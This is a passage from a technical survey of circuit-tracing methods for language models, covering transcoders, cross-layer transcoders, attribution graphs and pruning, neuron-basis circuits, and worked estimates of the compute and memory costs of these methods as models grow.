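Head 1.4, which has two roles, is a mild case. Across the tasks a large model can do, a single head or MLP layer takes part in many unrelated computations. Even when a search finds the right heads and layers, their roles can change from task to task.

Dividing the model into single neurons only partly helps, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Ameisen and colleagues describe this mismatch as a major obstacle to understanding language models. Researchers have responded by training a second network to find better units, called features. A feature should be inactive on most text and represent one recognisable concept when it is active.

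The most common network of this kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which reconstructs the activations at one point in the model from a few features chosen from a large set. This helps researchers see what the model represents at that point, but not how an MLP layer turns some features into others. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames. Patching might show that, on one prompt, this feature just before an MLP layer makes another feature fire just after it. But it would not show whether Polish surnames always have this effect or whether English surnames would have it too, because an SAE feature typically mixes very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

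### Transcoders for single layers

A transcoder imitates the MLP layer itself. It receives the same input x as the layer and tries to produce the same output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The feature's encoder vector, a row of W_enc, determines what it responds to. Its decoder vector, a column of W_dec, determines what it writes to the residual stream. There are usually far more features than the stream has dimensions. Training minimises

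‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ · Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term penalises imitation errors, and the second penalises feature activity, which keeps most features at zero. The researcher sets the balance between them with λ.

What researchers gain is a simple rule for how features affect each other. All of the MLP's nonlinearity now sits inside the features, and what they write just adds up in the stream. So the contribution of feature i to the input of feature j, in a later layer at the same token, is

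(activation of i) × (decoder vector of i · encoder vector of j)

The activation depends on the prompt, but the dot product depends only on the weights, so in principle it describes the connection on every prompt. The contribution can reach another token position only through an attention head. Dunefsky and colleagues multiply by that head's copying matrices and its attention share, but they don't try to explain that share.

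The same calculation, with the model's token vectors in place of a decoder vector, shows which tokens directly activate a feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which identify it as a surname feature without the need to run the model on any text.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much such information reveals by interpreting features "blind", without looking at any text that activates them. For one feature in the ninth layer, they traced the strongest contributions back to features for a semicolon, a year, surnames and an opening bracket. They guessed that it fires on semicolons inside academic citations, then confirmed this by looking at the text that activated it most. The program found the contributions, but people chose which ones to follow and made the guess.

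Transcoder features are about as easy to interpret as SAE features. When Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 of each from Pythia-410M without knowing which was which, they found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. On models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also preserved the model's predictions as well as or better than SAEs with the same number of active features. However, the researchers had tuned the learning rate on transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

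They also returned to the Greater-Than task, where an MLP near the end of GPT-2 Small contributes much of the model's performance. They replaced this MLP with a transcoder, kept only the k features that varied most across prompts, and compared this with keeping the k neurons that varied most. With fewer than 24 units, features performed better than neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the model's performance. The 24th feature raised all years about equally, and performance dropped sharply when they added it. Even the full transcoder performed worse than the original MLP.

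### Cross-layer transcoders

When each layer has its own transcoder, the same concept tends to recur across layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven consecutive features that all represented Copenhagen. Such chains lengthen a graph without adding information, and a single missing link makes it impossible to trace the path back any further.

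Their remedy is the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for that layer's MLP output and for each later one. With xˡ as the residual stream at layer l, the activations and the reconstructed MLP output are

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σₖ W_decᵏ→ˡ aᵏ, summed over all layers k up to l

JumpReLU outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. If yˡ is the real MLP output, the training loss is

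Σₗ ‖ŷˡ − yˡ‖² + λ · Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,ᵢˡ‖ · aᵢˡ)

Here ‖W_dec,ᵢˡ‖ is the length of the vector formed by joining all of feature i's decoder vectors, and c is another constant the researcher picks. Because tanh flattens out, the penalty increases little when an already strongly active feature becomes stronger. The penalty therefore acts roughly like a count of active features.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a considerable up-front cost. The largest had these properties:

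| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in total | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The CLT reduced the seven Copenhagen features to features in the first layer. For that prompt, the average path from the input tokens to the output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders. The shorter path may be less faithful to the model. In the per-layer version, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other from layer to layer, and if the model works that way, the CLT graph doesn't show it.

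### From the model to a graph for one prompt

The replacement model is the original model with every MLP output replaced by the CLT's reconstruction and attention left unchanged. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The prompts were fairly hard: the original was right on them but less than 80% confident. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that the company's own CLT, trained on GPT-2 Small, reached 59% token accuracy.

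A model that gives a different answer half the time is a poor guide to the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which is valid for one prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Store its attention shares and the denominators of its normalisation steps, which rescale the stream before each layer reads it.
2. Feed the stored residual stream to the CLT to find out which features are active.
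3. At every layer and token position, subtract the CLT's reconstruction from the real MLP output. Add the difference back in as a constant, the error term.
4. Hold the attention shares and denominators at their stored values.

This model reproduces the original's output on the prompt exactly. The match is not evidence that the features are good, because the error terms would guarantee it even if the CLT were useless.

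The freezing in step 4 makes all direct effects between features linear. The attribution graph then has four kinds of node: the active features at each token position, the token vectors of the prompt, the error terms, and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is a virtual weight. It measures how strongly the decoder vectors of s line up with the encoder vector of t, summed over every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. To compute it, a program starts at t's encoder vector and runs one backward pass with the nonlinearities frozen, which yields all edges into t at once. They add up to t's input before its threshold.

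Edge attribution patching also relies on gradients, which can be badly wrong where the model's response is nonlinear. The local replacement model is linear between one feature and the next, so its gradients are exact for that model. The original model may still respond differently when someone changes one of its values.

### Influence and pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ranking nodes by their direct edges to the output would miss those that act through other nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues count all paths. They take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide by the total weight entering the target, so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. These shares form a matrix A, with one row for each target and one column for each source. A² then holds the strengths of all two-step paths, A³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total is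 the influence matrix

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix.

Suppose a graph has four nodes: a token T, an error node E, a feature F and an output L. The edge weights are 6 from T to F, −2 from E to F, 4 from F to L and 1 from E to L. The absolute weights of F's inputs sum to 8, so T's share is 6/8 = 0.75 and E's is 2/8 = 0.25. The absolute weights of L's inputs sum to 5, so F's share is 4/5 = 0.8 and E's is 1/5 = 0.2. T and E have no inputs, so their rows contain only zeros.

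| Target | From T | From E | From F |
|---|---|---|---|
| F in matrix A | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| L in matrix A | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| F in matrix B | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| L in matrix B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The token has no edge to the output, but it has an influence of 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 through the feature. The error node's influence rises from 0.20 to 0.40 because it also has an influence of 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 through the feature. When a graph has several output tokens, the method averages their rows in B, weighting each row by the model's probability for that token.

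The 0.60 in the example is also the graph's replacement score, the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens. The other 0.40 starts at an error node and can't be traced further. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the CLT's graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and the per-layer graph only 0.37. The completeness score is more lenient because it gives credit for each step whose inputs the features explain, even if the path later ends in an error. The two graphs had almost the same completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78.

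To prune the graph, the program sorts the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones as long as their combined influence stays within 80% of the total. In the example, F and T together hold 1.4 of 1.8, or 78%. Adding E would exceed the limit, so the program removes it. The program then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share by its target's influence, and keeps the edges that make up 98% of the total score. Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, and the graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

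Ameisen and colleagues chose both limits by hand and call them arbitrary. The limit for nodes makes a large difference to what a reader sees, as in this graph for the acronym that completes "The International Advanced Security Group (IA":

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

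Because the calculation uses absolute values, a feature that suppresses an answer ranks as high as one that promotes it. Still, over 20 prompts, influence predicted the effect of removing a feature on the original model's output better than the feature's direct edge or activation did. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and the measured effect was 0.72.

Software now carries out all of these steps. The open-source library circuit-tracer, which Hanna and others released in 2025, computes attribution graphs, prunes them and runs interventions. It needs a prompt and a model with trained transcoders. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) provide software for the training step as well. They trained a CLT with 65,536 features in each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B and passed it to circuit-tracer. On this model and GPT-2, they report replacement scores of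 about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. A person only has to choose the settings to get from a prompt to a pruned graph. However, the pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, which researchers sort by hand into groups with similar roles, called supernodes.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced its answer, 95. Addition is a convenient test because a researcher can check each feature on every possible input. They ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. For example, a feature for a particular total appears as a diagonal line.

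The graph starts with features for different properties of 36 and 59, then splits into parallel paths. One path handles the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" feed a feature that is active only for that combination, which feeds features for a sum that ends in 5. Other paths handle the size of the numbers with low or moderate precision. Features for "around 30" and "around 59" lead to a feature for a sum of around 92. The paths combine near the output to give 95, the number close to 92 that ends in 5.

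Ameisen and colleagues call the features for combinations of inputs lookup-table features. The network needs an intermediate step like this because a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. A feature that detected a total of 5 directly would have to fire for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Those two cases use the same four contributions as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, paired differently. If the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are both above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the feature would also fire for a total of 4 or 6.

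To test the graph, the researchers set one group of features at a time to the negative of its normal activation and watched the later groups and the answer:

- Suppressing "ends in 6" weakened the whole last-digit path and left the path for size mostly intact. Haiku now confidently answered 98.
- Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91.
- Suppressing the rough size of either number weakened the features for the sum's size and left the last-digit path alone.
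- Suppressing the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 spread the answer over a range of about five numbers.

The two paths seem to be separate, since the researchers could disturb one without much effect on the other. The exact wrong answers are harder to explain. Reading 98 as the correct tens digit followed by the last digit of 9 + 9 doesn't account for the second experiment, which should then have given 92. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into the numbers.

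Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is also built into the method. With attention frozen, changing a feature almost has to change the features it directly feeds, because the graph's edges and the experiment use the same decoder and encoder vectors. Results further downstream, such as the effect of "ends in 6" on the final answer, are the informative ones.

The circuit for 36 + 59 also applies to other sums. Ameisen and colleagues examined the virtual weights between all features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums, leaving out routes through attention. Most of the connections made sense and followed the same order, with input features feeding lookup-table features, which feed features for the sum. Haiku seems to combine several rough rules that give the full answer only in the last layers, rather than carrying digits as children learn to do at school.

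Outside such a narrow domain, the virtual weights are much less useful. Millions of features share one residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them by accident even if they never fire together. In the 18-layer model, a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights connected features that never fired together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Dunefsky and colleagues had hoped that the prompt-independent part of a connection would show how the model behaves in general. At this scale, researchers first have to filter the weights by which features are active together, and the filter strongly affects which connections look important.

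Goodfire's study of the Greater-Than task also shows how much a graph can depend on its prompt. The CLT graph for GPT-2 Small, built from the single prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", contained features that fire just before the larger numbers in a sequence, which fits the task. But the most influential one favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. The neurons in the earlier hand analysis did respond to the starting year. Another CLT feature had an effect only for starting years between 6 and 14. Goodfire suspects that there are many similar features for other ranges, which a graph for 1711 would not contain.

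### Tracing neurons without a dictionary

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption behind building graphs from transcoders, which is that neurons are too entangled to use directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they argue that neurons did poorly in earlier comparisons because researchers measured them at the wrong place and scored them with the wrong method.

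An MLP layer first computes a value for each neuron and then mixes these values into a vector that it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons used the entries of that vector as "neurons", while Arora and colleagues used the values before mixing. The layer applies its nonlinearity to each of these values separately, which favors keeping distinct information in distinct neurons, and nothing similar applies to the entries of the mixed vector.

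They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with subject–verb agreement, using four sets of template sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should be followed by "have", not "has". For each set, they scored the units on 300 pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. They then kept the k highest-scoring units, fixed all others at their average, and measured the logit difference on 40 new pairs. For comparison, they did the same with features from Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs.

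When Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients for scoring, neurons measured before the layer mixes them into its outputs gave circuits about 100 times smaller than the outputs did. SAE features still did somewhat better. The researchers closed this gap by switching to RelP, which needs one backward pass instead of the ten their integrated gradients took.

RelP uses much the same method as the local replacement model. It freezes the attention shares, the normalisation denominators and the curved part of each MLP's activation function, then takes the gradient. In Llama's MLPs, a neuron's value is the product of two quantities that both depend on the input, and multiplying the input by the gradient counts such a product twice. For y = x · x at x = 3, the output is 9, but the input times the gradient is 3 × 6 = 18. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each of these products. It needs no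 error nodes because it uses the model's own neurons.

With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons was enough to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly, and removing those neurons nearly eliminated the preference. Results on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, were consistent with this. But RelP's advantage may be limited to small units. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where the units are whole heads and MLP layers, its average score on Llama 3.1 was no better than that of plain edge attribution patching.

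The connections were less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness, which is too many to read as a diagram.

They also repeated three of Anthropic's case studies on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B: state capitals, addition, and antonyms in several languages. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the program returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", that Anthropic had found with a CLT in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Across 50 questions of this kind, changing a single neuron was usually enough to switch the answer from the capital to the name of the state.

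For addition, they found neurons that track the last digit of the sum, at least one for each digit. One of them separates sums ending in 1 from all others almost perfectly. Its automatically generated description mentions the word "and" before lists but nothing about sums. They did not look for counterparts to the lookup-table features.

These results seem to contradict Ameisen and colleagues, who compared CLTs and per-layer transcoders with neurons in 2025. CLTs did best on every measure, and both kinds of transcoder were far better than neurons. But Ameisen and colleagues set every neuron with an activation below a cut-off to zero, because strongly active neurons are easier to interpret. A weakly active neuron can still matter for the answer. Arora and colleagues object that Anthropic never reported the simpler test of keeping its tracing method and using all neurons in place of the CLT.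 The comparison by Dunefsky and colleagues on Greater-Than has a similar weakness, since it selected neurons by how much they varied rather than by their effect on the output.

The two studies also measured different things. Ameisen and colleagues tested how well a limited number of active units can replace all of a model's MLPs on ordinary text, and how easy those units are to interpret. Arora and colleagues tested how few units carry one grammatical contrast when all other units are held at their averages. Neurons could do well on the second test and badly on the first. The 2026 tests compared neurons with SAEs, not transcoders, so neither study compares CLTs with unthresholded neurons on equal terms.

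Neurons now look like a serious alternative for locating the parts of a model that produce a behaviour, and they are available for any open model without training a dictionary first. It is less clear that they are as easy to understand. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that better ways to group and describe them are needed.

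## What the computation costs as models grow

Tracing neurons doesn't require training a transcoder, and edge attribution patching (EAP) doesn't require testing every edge. On GPT-2 Small, a patient researcher can manage without either shortcut. On larger models, the compute needed to train a transcoder or test every edge rises steeply, for different reasons.

### Counting the edges

Conmy and colleagues gave every attention head three separate inputs, for its query, key and value, and any earlier component can write to each of them. In a model with L layers of H heads, every layer has H + 1 components (the heads and one MLP), and the token vectors count as one more sender. The number of edges is then

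- 3H × [L + (H + 1) × L(L − 1)/2] into the heads
- (H + 1) × L(L + 1)/2 into the MLPs
- 1 + L(H + 1) into the output

| Edges | GPT-2 Small (12 layers, 12 heads) | 80 layers, 64 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Into heads | 31,320 | 39,452,160 |
| Into MLPs | 1,014 | 210,600 |
| Into the output | 157 | 5,201 |
| Total | 32,491 | 39,667,961 |

The larger model has 36 times as many heads as GPT-2 Small and over 1,200 times as many edges. It has the same dimensions as the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, except that in those models several heads share one key input and one value input. With eight shared sets per layer, the larger model would have about 16.7 million edges.

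Treating each token position separately, which ACDC's docstring graph didn't do, further multiplies the number of edges. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) counts about 590,000 edges for GPT-2 Small and 25.7 million for Llama-3-8B on the indirect-object (IOI) task. These counts are 16 to 18 times as high as without positions, even though an IOI prompt is only one sentence long.

ACDC needs about one forward pass per edge, and these passes must run in sequence because each test depends on the earlier cuts. Extra GPUs can split up the prompts within a pass but can't test different edges at the same time. EAP needs three passes, whether the model has 30,000 edges or 40 million.

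### Run times and memory

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, timed ACDC, EAP and their own mask-learning method on IOI in GPT-2 Small. All runs used one Nvidia H100 GPU, and all circuits kept about 3.4% of the edges. The last column gives the KL divergence from the full model with 200 examples, where lower is better.

| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples | KL divergence |
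|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5 h 13 min | 11 h 19 min | not run | 0.92 |
| EAP | 21 s | 43 s | 3 h 24 min | 3.47 |
| Edge Pruning | 46 min | 49 min | 51 min | 0.25 |

With 200 examples, ACDC took 0.58 seconds per edge. At that speed, it would take 265 days on the model with 39.7 million edges. This is an underestimate, because each pass through such a large model would take much longer.

Edge Pruning's run time barely changes as the dataset grows because Bhaskar and colleagues fixed the number of training steps. If a researcher trained for several rounds on all 100,000 examples, each round would add to the run time.

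Reported run times vary a lot between studies. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) cites 8 minutes for ACDC on IOI with 50 examples, while another study measured 99 minutes. Run time depends on the number of examples, the threshold and the hardware, so only comparisons within one study are reliable.

EAP's speed comes at a cost in memory. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports these peaks on GPT-2:

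| Method | Peak memory |
|---|---|
| EAP | 73 GB |
| Edge Pruning | 33 GB |
| Node pruning (the paper's own method) | 6 GB |

The same comparison lists run times for EAP and Edge Pruning that match those of Bhaskar and colleagues to the second, so they are probably not new measurements. EAP used 73 GB partly because the program loaded all the examples as a single batch. Smaller batches need less memory, but even these can barely fit on a GPU. *Discursive Circuits* (2025) reports using EAP to find a circuit in GPT-2 Medium in about a minute, but running it on a 48 GB GPU required processing the 32 examples one at a time.

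Memory becomes a problem in large models because EAP has to keep the difference between the clean and corrupted output of every sender until the backward pass supplies the gradients. The 80-layer model has 5,201 senders. If each output is a vector of 8,192 numbers at two bytes per number, EAP has to store roughly 85 MB per token, compared with 0.24 MB for GPT-2 Small. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, that is about 85 GB, which is more than an 80 GB H100 can hold even without the model. Programs can reduce this by storing each head's output in the shorter form it has before its last matrix multiplication, and redoing that step when they need it.

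Edge Pruning has a similar problem, because it stores the outputs of all earlier components separately instead of summing them in the residual stream. Bhaskar and colleagues still ran it on CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million edges. The task was to evaluate Boolean expressions, with inputs of at most 72 tokens. Each run used 32 H100s for about 35 hours, or 1,120 GPU-hours, and produced a circuit of 1,041 or 1,464 edges, depending on the prompt style. Both circuits were within three percentage points of the full model's accuracy. The researchers could explain only a small part of either circuit, a pair of attention heads that seems to combine the two sides of an "and" or an "or".

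Masks over nodes take much less memory than masks over edges. The node-pruning method handled Llama 3.1 8B on a single 40 GB GPU, but its output doesn't show which of the remaining nodes feed into which.

### Speeding up ACDC

Another way to save time is to keep ACDC's search but speed up each pass by storing numbers with fewer bits, which also saves memory. In *PAHQ*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) first tried reducing every number in the model from 32 bits to 8, but the search stopped working. On IOI, its agreement with the hand-made circuit fell from an AUC of 0.98 to 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. Patching one edge often changes the output by less than the smallest step an 8-bit number can represent, so rounding erases the effect.

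PAHQ, short for Per Attention Head Quantization, keeps 32 bits only for the head whose edge the program is testing. The other heads use 8 bits and the rest of the model uses 16. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, this had the following effect:

| | ACDC | ACDC with PAHQ |
|---|---|---|
| Run time | 99 min | 21 min |
| Memory | 6.2 GB | 4.2 GB |
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Faithfulness | 0.92 | 0.85 |

Each test needs the 32-bit weights of a different head, and much of the gain depends on fetching them while the GPU does the 8-bit work. Without that overlap, the run took 94 minutes, hardly less than ordinary ACDC.

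PAHQ makes ACDC almost five times as fast. The number of edges grows with the square of the number of heads, so a model with only about 2.2 times as many heads would cancel this speedup, even if each pass took no longer. The largest model tested was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters. The *PAHQ* paper concludes that the method doesn't solve the problem of scale.

Researchers still use ACDC mainly on models of about this size. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran it on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They extracted every circuit three times because the results differ from run to run, and they recommend keeping the edges that appear in most runs. Following that advice multiplies the computation by the number of runs.

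### Training a cross-layer transcoder

Most of the computation for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) goes into training them, before the first graph is made. Ameisen and colleagues estimated how much computation this training would take for two of Google's open Gemma 2 models. A CLT with 2 million features for the 2B model would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 210 H100 hours if the GPUs run at half their maximum speed. One with 5 million features for the 9B model would take 6.9 × 10²¹ operations, or about 3,844 hours.

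A short formula roughly reproduces both figures. A CLT feature has one encoder vector and, on average, about half as many decoder vectors as the model has layers, all as wide as the residual stream. Training takes about six operations per parameter and token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. So

operations ≈ 6 × features × width × (layers/2 + 1) × training tokens

The last column of the table applies this to a hypothetical large model.

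| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Hypothetical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 26 | 42 | 100 |
| Width | 2,304 | 3,584 | 16,384 |
| CLT features | 2 million | 5 million | 100 million |
| Training tokens for the CLT | 1 billion | 3 billion | 100 billion |
| CLT parameters | 65 billion | 394 billion | 84 trillion |
| Operations by the formula | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 7.1 × 10²¹ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Anthropic's estimate | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²¹ | none |
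| H100 hours at half speed | 210 | 3,844 | 28 million |

For comparison, Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model of 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so the hypothetical CLT would take more computation than training that whole model. The Gemma CLTs take far less computation relative to their models. Google trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens, which takes about 4.3 × 10²³ operations by the same rule of six, so its CLT would add less than 2%.

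The hypothetical figure rests on guesses about the number of features and tokens. Ameisen and colleagues used 30 million features and about 16 billion tokens for their largest CLT on Claude 3.5 Haiku. With those two numbers, the hypothetical model's CLT would take 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the hypothetical figure. Nobody knows how many features would be enough for a model of that size.

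Better software could reduce the computation further. Only a few hundred features are active on any token, but ordinary matrix multiplication also computes the zero contributions of the inactive ones. Sparse kernels are GPU programs that skip those calculations. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that such kernels could reduce computation by a factor of up to half the number of layers, or 50 in the hypothetical case, but they hadn't built them. With the full reduction and the smaller numbers of features and tokens, the total would be about 5 × 10²² operations, or 27,000 H100 hours. Different reasonable assumptions can therefore change the estimate by a factor of 1,000.

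Each feature in a per-layer transcoder has only one decoder vector, so with the same number of features, per-layer transcoders would need about a twenty-fifth as much compute as CLTs on the hypothetical model. But Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs did as well or better with the same training compute, because they need fewer features.

### What the training runs took in practice

Draye and colleagues used their open-source library, CLT-Forge, to train a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B with about a million features on 300 million tokens. The formula predicts that this takes 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 19 H100-hours at half of peak speed. The run took 17 hours on eight H100s, which is 136 GPU-hours, or about seven times the prediction. Moving data probably accounts for much of the gap. Anthropic's estimates are therefore a better guide to what a well-tuned system could achieve than to what a university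 group should plan for.

CLT-Forge includes a form of sparse decoding. It looks up the decoder vectors of the active features and adds them whenever that is faster than the full multiplication. For a CLT as wide as the Llama CLT, sparse decoding is faster when fewer than about 100 features are active per token, a level the run had reached a third of the way through training.

Memory shapes the design of these systems as much as arithmetic does. The CLT for Gemma 2 9B would have over 40 times as many parameters as the model it explains, far too many for one GPU. Both Anthropic and Draye et al. therefore split the features across GPUs. Because a feature can write to many layers, the GPUs must add up their partial predictions for every layer on every batch. Ameisen et al. note that, for the same amount of arithmetic per GPU, a CLT needs L times the network traffic of per-layer transcoders, where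 L is the number of layers in the model.

The training data takes up space too. A program can either compute the MLP inputs and outputs as it goes or store them beforehand. Storing them is faster if the training reuses them, but for the Llama run they would have filled about 20 TB. Draye and colleagues reduced this to around 4 TB with 8-bit numbers and file compression. (They also give the largest saving as a factor of 3.6, which would leave nearer 6 TB.)

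Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes the same problem on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model that is much larger, with about a trillion parameters. Goodfire wanted the residual stream at one layer for 3 billion tokens. At 100 tokens per second, collecting it would have taken almost a year.

Software that serves large models to users is much faster, but it isn't designed for reading out internal values. It merges different users' texts into one batch, cuts long texts into pieces, and divides the model among eight GPUs. Goodfire modified one such program, SGLang, in three ways:

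1. It reads the residual stream just after the eight GPUs have combined their results for a layer, so it doesn't have to assemble the pieces itself.
2. It copies the values into a spare area of GPU memory and moves them to disk in the background, so that the model never has to wait.
3. It records which text and position each value came from, and uses this to put the texts back together.

This approach reached 14,000 tokens per second on eight GPUs. Ten groups of eight GPUs can finish the job in six hours, or 480 GPU-hours. A simpler approach on the same hardware would have needed close to a week. The compressed result filled about 33 TB.

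Goodfire used this data to train a sparse autoencoder, not a transcoder. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) would need two sets of values for each of the model's 61 layers. If those values compressed as well as Goodfire's data did, storing them for 3 billion tokens would take about 4,000 TB. Goodfire has shown that collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model is affordable, but the cost of a full set of transcoders for a model that size is still an extrapolation.

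### The cost of each graph

Researchers can reuse a trained cross-layer transcoder for any number of prompts on the same model. Most of the time needed to compute an attribution graph goes to backward passes through the original model, one for each active feature. Ameisen and colleagues describe this time as linear in the number of active features. A longer prompt has more active features, and each pass covers more tokens, so the total time grows at least with the square of the prompt's length.

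The next table gives a rough upper estimate for a model with 405 billion parameters. The estimate is based on 235 active features per token (as in Claude 3.5 Haiku), two operations per parameter per token in each backward pass, and GPUs running at half speed. The true figures should be lower because the frozen backward pass skips the MLPs.

| Prompt length | Active features | Possible edges | H100 time |
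|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 4,700 | 11 million | 2.5 minutes |
| 1,000 tokens | 235,000 | 28 billion | 106 hours |
| 10,000 tokens | 2.35 million | 2.8 trillion | 10,600 hours |

For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes build only part of the graph. The program starts at the output, computes the inputs of the most influential features first, and stops at a set number of nodes. It treats everything it hasn't explored as unexplained. This limits the number of passes, but it leaves more of the computation out of the graph.

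For small models, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports times of only 14 to 24 minutes per prompt on a single L4, a small GPU, including automatic feature grouping. Testing the groups took more computation. For one of the study's four subject areas, the full set of swap experiments with random controls took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. The other three areas took 0.6 to 1.6 hours each.

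Patching is also slower than gradients for CLT features, by a factor of about eight in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026). Gradient scores for 2,000 prompts took about 24 hours on one A40, an older data-centre GPU, or 43 seconds per prompt. Patching, which removed features one at a time, took about 200 hours, or 6 minutes per prompt.

### Which costs matter, and to whom

At an assumed price of $2.50 per H100 hour, the estimates for Gemma 2 come to about $500 for the 2B model and $10,000 for the 9B model. If a less experienced group needs seven times as many hours, as the CLT-Forge run did, the 9B estimate rises to $70,000. That is a lot for a university group, but once one group has paid it and published its transcoders, others pay only for the graphs, which take minutes on one GPU if the prompts are short. University groups are more likely to run out of GPU memory than time. ACDC is the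 only method that run time alone rules out for them on models with many billions of parameters.

For a company with a frontier model, the hypothetical CLT would cost about $70 million at the same price and occupy 10,000 H100s for almost four months. Few companies would spend that on explaining one model when the same GPUs could train the next one, which would need a new CLT. At the low end of the estimate, the CLT would cost about $70,000, which such a company could easily afford. The actual cost depends on how many features a large model needs and how well the sparse kernels work.

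Long prompts are harder to make affordable because users pay for them again with every graph. Based on the table above, a complete graph for a single token after 10,000 tokens of reasoning could cost up to $26,000.

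## What attribution graphs leave out

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, in which cross-layer transcoder (CLT) features stand in for the MLP layers, but researchers want to understand the original model. Part of the gap between the two comes from inaccuracy that better transcoders could reduce. The rest comes from the design of the graphs, which omit some of what the original model does.

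### Reconstruction error and graph scores

The normalised reconstruction error compares a real MLP output y with the CLT's version ŷ. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) equates it with the fraction of variance unexplained, which is

error = Σ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ‖y − ȳ‖²

where ȳ is the average output. An error of 100% is no better than guessing the average every time. With their largest CLTs, Ameisen and colleagues got about 11.5% on the 18-layer model and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

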